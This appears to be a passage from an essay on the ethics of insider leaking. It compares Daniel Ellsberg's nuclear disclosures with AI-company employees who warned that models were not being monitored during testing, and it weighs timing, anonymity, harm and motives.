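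Neither theory fits AI companies exactly. No electorate gave OpenAI authority over its secrets, so an employee who leaks them isn't overruling voters. The case against leaking from a company depends more on the employee's promises and on the damage the leak could do.

### Ellsberg's advice not to wait

Ellsberg thought that insiders, including himself, waited too long to leak. On his first day at the Pentagon in 1964, the government told the public that its air raids on Vietnam were a limited response to an unprovoked attack. Ellsberg knew this was false, but it didn't occur to him to expose it, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Daniel Ellsberg On Whistleblowing* (2018). Congress then authorised the war, and he leaked the Pentagon Papers seven years later.

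In the summer of 2014, billboards at bus stops in Washington carried Daniel Ellsberg's advice to insiders: "DON'T DO WHAT I DID. DON'T WAIT". The text below, quoted by Common Dreams, urged them to release documents that reveal lies, crimes or "internal projections of costs and dangers". He repeated the advice in an interview with Feldman, *Don't Wait Until the Bombs Are Falling*, during a period of tension with North Korea. He said that if he had still had access to official estimates of what a war there would cost, he would have considered giving them to the press and Congress.

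At a talk in April 2018, Ellsberg said that some secrets should come out and others could only do harm, and he left it to each insider to tell them apart. He also advised people to stay in their jobs until they had collected enough evidence, which can be hard to do without waiting too long.

### What can go wrong with speaking early?

Evidence is usually weaker before a disaster than after it. An insider may have seen one draft of a plan that officials later reject, or one bad test result caused by a fault that engineers are about to fix. But Ellsberg was asking for projections that the government had already made. A casualty estimate proves what officials expected when they decided to risk a war, even though it doesn't prove that the war will happen. Evidence can also go out of date. By 1971, when Ellsberg was holding back his nuclear papers, the main war plan already allowed the president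 to spare China.

False alarms make an insider less credible, and may make the next insider less credible too. The House Democrat who said extreme predictions usually damage the people who make them was describing a real risk. An insider can reduce it by making a narrow claim that others can check, such as "The company isn't monitoring this model during testing." That claim is either true or false today, and making it doesn't require predicting what the model will do.

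Insiders who speak publicly may also lose their access and influence. Ellsberg probably did more to change the nuclear war plan in 1961, as an adviser with a security clearance, than he did as a public critic. If he had gone to the newspapers that spring, he would have written no more policy drafts. But people who stay to keep their influence can always find a reason to stay another year. Staying makes sense while someone with authority is still considering the warning. Once an insider's superiors have rejected it, the insider has much less influence to lose.

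Anonymity could let insiders speak out and keep their jobs. Delmas accepts it because the penalties for leakers are so severe, and Martin, who studies the suppression of dissent, prefers anonymous leaking to legal protections that often fail. Sagar insists that leakers must identify themselves so that the public can judge whether they are disinterested. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), a review of his work, adds that anonymous leaks feed conspiracy theories. Anonymity is easier to defend when the leaker provides a document that is evidence on its own than when they offer only an opinion. POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* warns that anonymity is getting harder to achieve.

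Finally, the public may not be ready to listen. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, pointed out that the Pentagon Papers came out when Americans were increasingly questioning the war, and asked whether people would have admired Ellsberg as much if he had leaked them two years sooner. The Taiwan study supports this objection, since hardly anyone noticed it online until tension over Taiwan rose. However, once a document is public, people can find and use it when a crisis comes.

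Ellsberg admitted that a leak has only a slim chance of changing policy, but he thought that chance was worth an insider's own freedom if enough lives were at stake. This is a good argument for personal sacrifice, because one prison sentence is a small harm compared with millions of deaths, but it doesn't justify a leak that could itself cause a disaster. Suppose that publishing a weakness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a war and a 1 in 500 chance of starting one. The leak would then make war more likely, and the more people the war would kill, the worse the leak would be.

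### Which facts does the public need?

Most dangerous secrets contain both a fact that voters could use and details that would mainly help an attacker, a thief or a rival. The table separates the two for five subjects.

| Subject | What the public needs to know | What could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Predelegation | That commanders could use nuclear weapons without a new order, and roughly when | Which communication links fail, and how to imitate an order |
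| Minuteman launch codes | That the lock was not stopping crews from launching | The code itself, while crews still used it |
| Israel's nuclear arsenal | That it exists, and roughly how large it is | How to make the material or build a weapon |
| Security at an AI company | That many employees could steal a model, and whether the company has fixed this | How to get past the access controls |
| Dangerous abilities of an AI model | That the model failed a safety test and the company released it anyway | The harmful answers, and the prompts that produced them |

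Some of the harm from publishing a secret is temporary. The Air Force could change a launch code, and the old one would then be useless to an intruder. An insider who finds a weakness like that should normally tell someone who can repair it, and publish the details only after the repair. A weapon design that spreads stays useful to anyone who wants a bomb, because the physics behind it doesn't change. A stolen AI model would also be very hard to get back, since a thief can copy it.

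Secrecy can be dangerous too, as Valery Yarynich argued about the Soviet Dead Hand. The same argument applies to predelegation, because an enemy who thinks that killing the president would prevent retaliation has more reason to try it.

Leaks about AI can also harm the cause the leaker cares about. Publishing a company's training methods could help its rivals catch up, and so speed up a race that many AI insiders want to slow. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired said an article about the design of its Astra model had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

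Removing details from a leak also removes evidence. A newspaper can sometimes solve this by checking the full material privately and publishing less of it, as the Sunday Times did when it showed Mordechai Vanunu's evidence to weapons experts. Delmas praises Snowden for working with journalists who edited his documents. She is more critical of Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge collection of documents that included diplomatic cables. Prosecutors said the cables identified people who had talked to American diplomats in confidence. Delmas thinks this counts against the leak but doesn't necessarily make it wrong, because the leak also told the public so much about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

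### De George's conditions in two cases

Ellsberg planned to release his nuclear papers after the Pentagon Papers trial. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees are not known to have gone public, which raises the question of whether they should have.

Ellsberg easily meets the condition of serious harm, since he believed the war plan would kill 600 million people. The OpenAI case is less clear, because a break-in at another company is a real harm but a much smaller one than a nuclear war. The employees' case would be stronger if they had reason to think an unmonitored model could do much worse.

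**Telling superiors.** All three did, if Ellsberg's account of telling McGeorge Bundy about predelegation is right.

Ellsberg had reached the White House but had not tried every other channel. He could also have approached Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had successfully pushed for locks on nuclear weapons. It isn't publicly known whether the OpenAI employees went to the board. If they didn't, De George would not yet have considered it permissible for them to go to a newspaper. Delmas might have, if the employees had good reason to think the board would do nothing.

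Ellsberg's nuclear papers were mostly his own notes, which might not have convinced an impartial observer even after he leaked the Pentagon Papers. The OpenAI employees may have had better evidence, because a company's records should show which tests it monitored.

Publishing is easier to justify when there is strong evidence that publicity would work. Ellsberg had little such evidence. When he told reporters about predelegation in 1977, nothing is known to have changed. The OpenAI employees had more, because their request was more practical and the company had already given in to publicity over its exit agreements within a week. OpenAI's later replay of the breach suggests that better monitoring would have helped, but the employees could not have known that at the time.

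Under De George's rule, neither Ellsberg nor the OpenAI employees had a duty to publish. The employees would have been permitted to publish if they had first gone to the board, but an AI company may release a new model before the board replies. The rule would work better for fast-moving dangers if it set a deadline for the board's reply.

### Do motives and forecasts count against AI insiders?

AI insiders may have something to gain from a warning, such as fame, a book contract or a job with a rival. Some also feared AI before they joined the industry, so their alarm may reflect what they already believed more than what they saw at work. Jacob Coxon gave up equity and Daniel Kokotajlo risked his, which is good evidence that they were sincere, though they could still be wrong.

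Organisations attack a source's motives as a smokescreen to "cloud an issue", according to a description quoted in a reference book from H.W. Wilson. Delmas also separates why someone acted from whether the act was right. How much motives matter depends on the evidence. A leaker's desire for revenge doesn't make a genuine test report any less genuine. But when an insider offers only a personal estimate of the risk of extinction, readers have to rely on that person's judgement, and it is reasonable to ask what might have biased it.

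The objection that AI warnings are only forecasts is more serious. Sagar requires an immediate threat, and a prediction about AI systems that nobody has built would usually fail that test. Yet nuclear insiders were forecasting too. Nobody had fought the war in which Ellsberg expected 600 million people to die, and waiting for proof would have been absurd. But he could point to weapons, targets and orders that already existed. AI insiders have the strongest case when they too can point to existing evidence, such as a company's own tests that found a danger and were ignored by its managers.

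A forecast alone can justify a public warning, but it rarely justifies a leak. Coxon warned millions of people that AI could kill them, and he did so without publishing a company secret. If he had released the design of Anthropic's newest model, he would have helped its competitors without making his prediction easier to check.
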